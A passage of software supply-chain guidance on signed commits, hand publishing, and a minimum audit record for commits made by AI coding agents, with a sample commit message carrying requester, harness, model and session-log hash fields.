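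The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, suggests that when a security-critical library has a few trusted maintainers, they publish it by hand from their own computers instead of automating releases. This leaves no release workflow to hijack, but it is slower and depends on maintainers handling local credentials carefully. It also produces no automatic provenance, and maintainers have to keep agents away from the machine's publishing login.

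A company should require signed commits on its main branches, because it can give contributors signing keys and help using them. An open-source project gets most of the benefit by requiring signatures only from maintainers and on release tags. A maintainer can sign the commit for a newcomer's fix and still name the newcomer as the author. Both companies and open-source projects should still review signed commits.

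### A minimum record for each agent commit

A useful record lets an investigator get from a faulty release to the person who requested the change and the text that influenced the agent. Each agent commit needs at least the following:

1. The agent's own identity as committer, with a signature from a key that the agent can use only through its harness or hosting service.
2. The account of the person who gave the task. The harness or service fills this in from the login, because an agent could type any name.
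3. The harness, the model and their versions, so that the team can find related commits if one of them turns out to have a fault.
4. A link to the session log and the log's hash. The log should include the original request and any outside text the agent read, with credentials removed. The hash shows whether anyone has changed the log since.
5. The name of the person who approved the change and the exact commit they approved. Approval comes after the commit, so this belongs in the hosting platform's review record. SLSA's source attestations can carry the same information in signed form.
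6. For released software, a provenance attestation that links the package's hash to the commit.

The commit itself can hold the first four items. For the invoice feature, the message might read:

```
Add PDF invoices

Requested-by: Maria Lopez <maria@shop.example>
Agent-Harness: example-agent 4.2
Agent-Model: example-model 7
Agent-Log: https://logs.shop.example/sessions/8841
Agent-Log-SHA256: (hash of the log file)
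```

The labels are examples, and a consistent format matters more than their wording. The team has to set its merge tool to keep these lines when combining a pull request into one commit, and has to pay to store the logs. An open-source project can't demand private session logs from strangers, so it has to settle for the disclosures its rules require and a person who takes responsibility for the change.

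Teams should test the record before they need it. Once a month, someone can pick a released package at random and try to trace one agent-written line back to the original request. If that takes more than an hour, or the log has expired, the team still has time to fix the gap.
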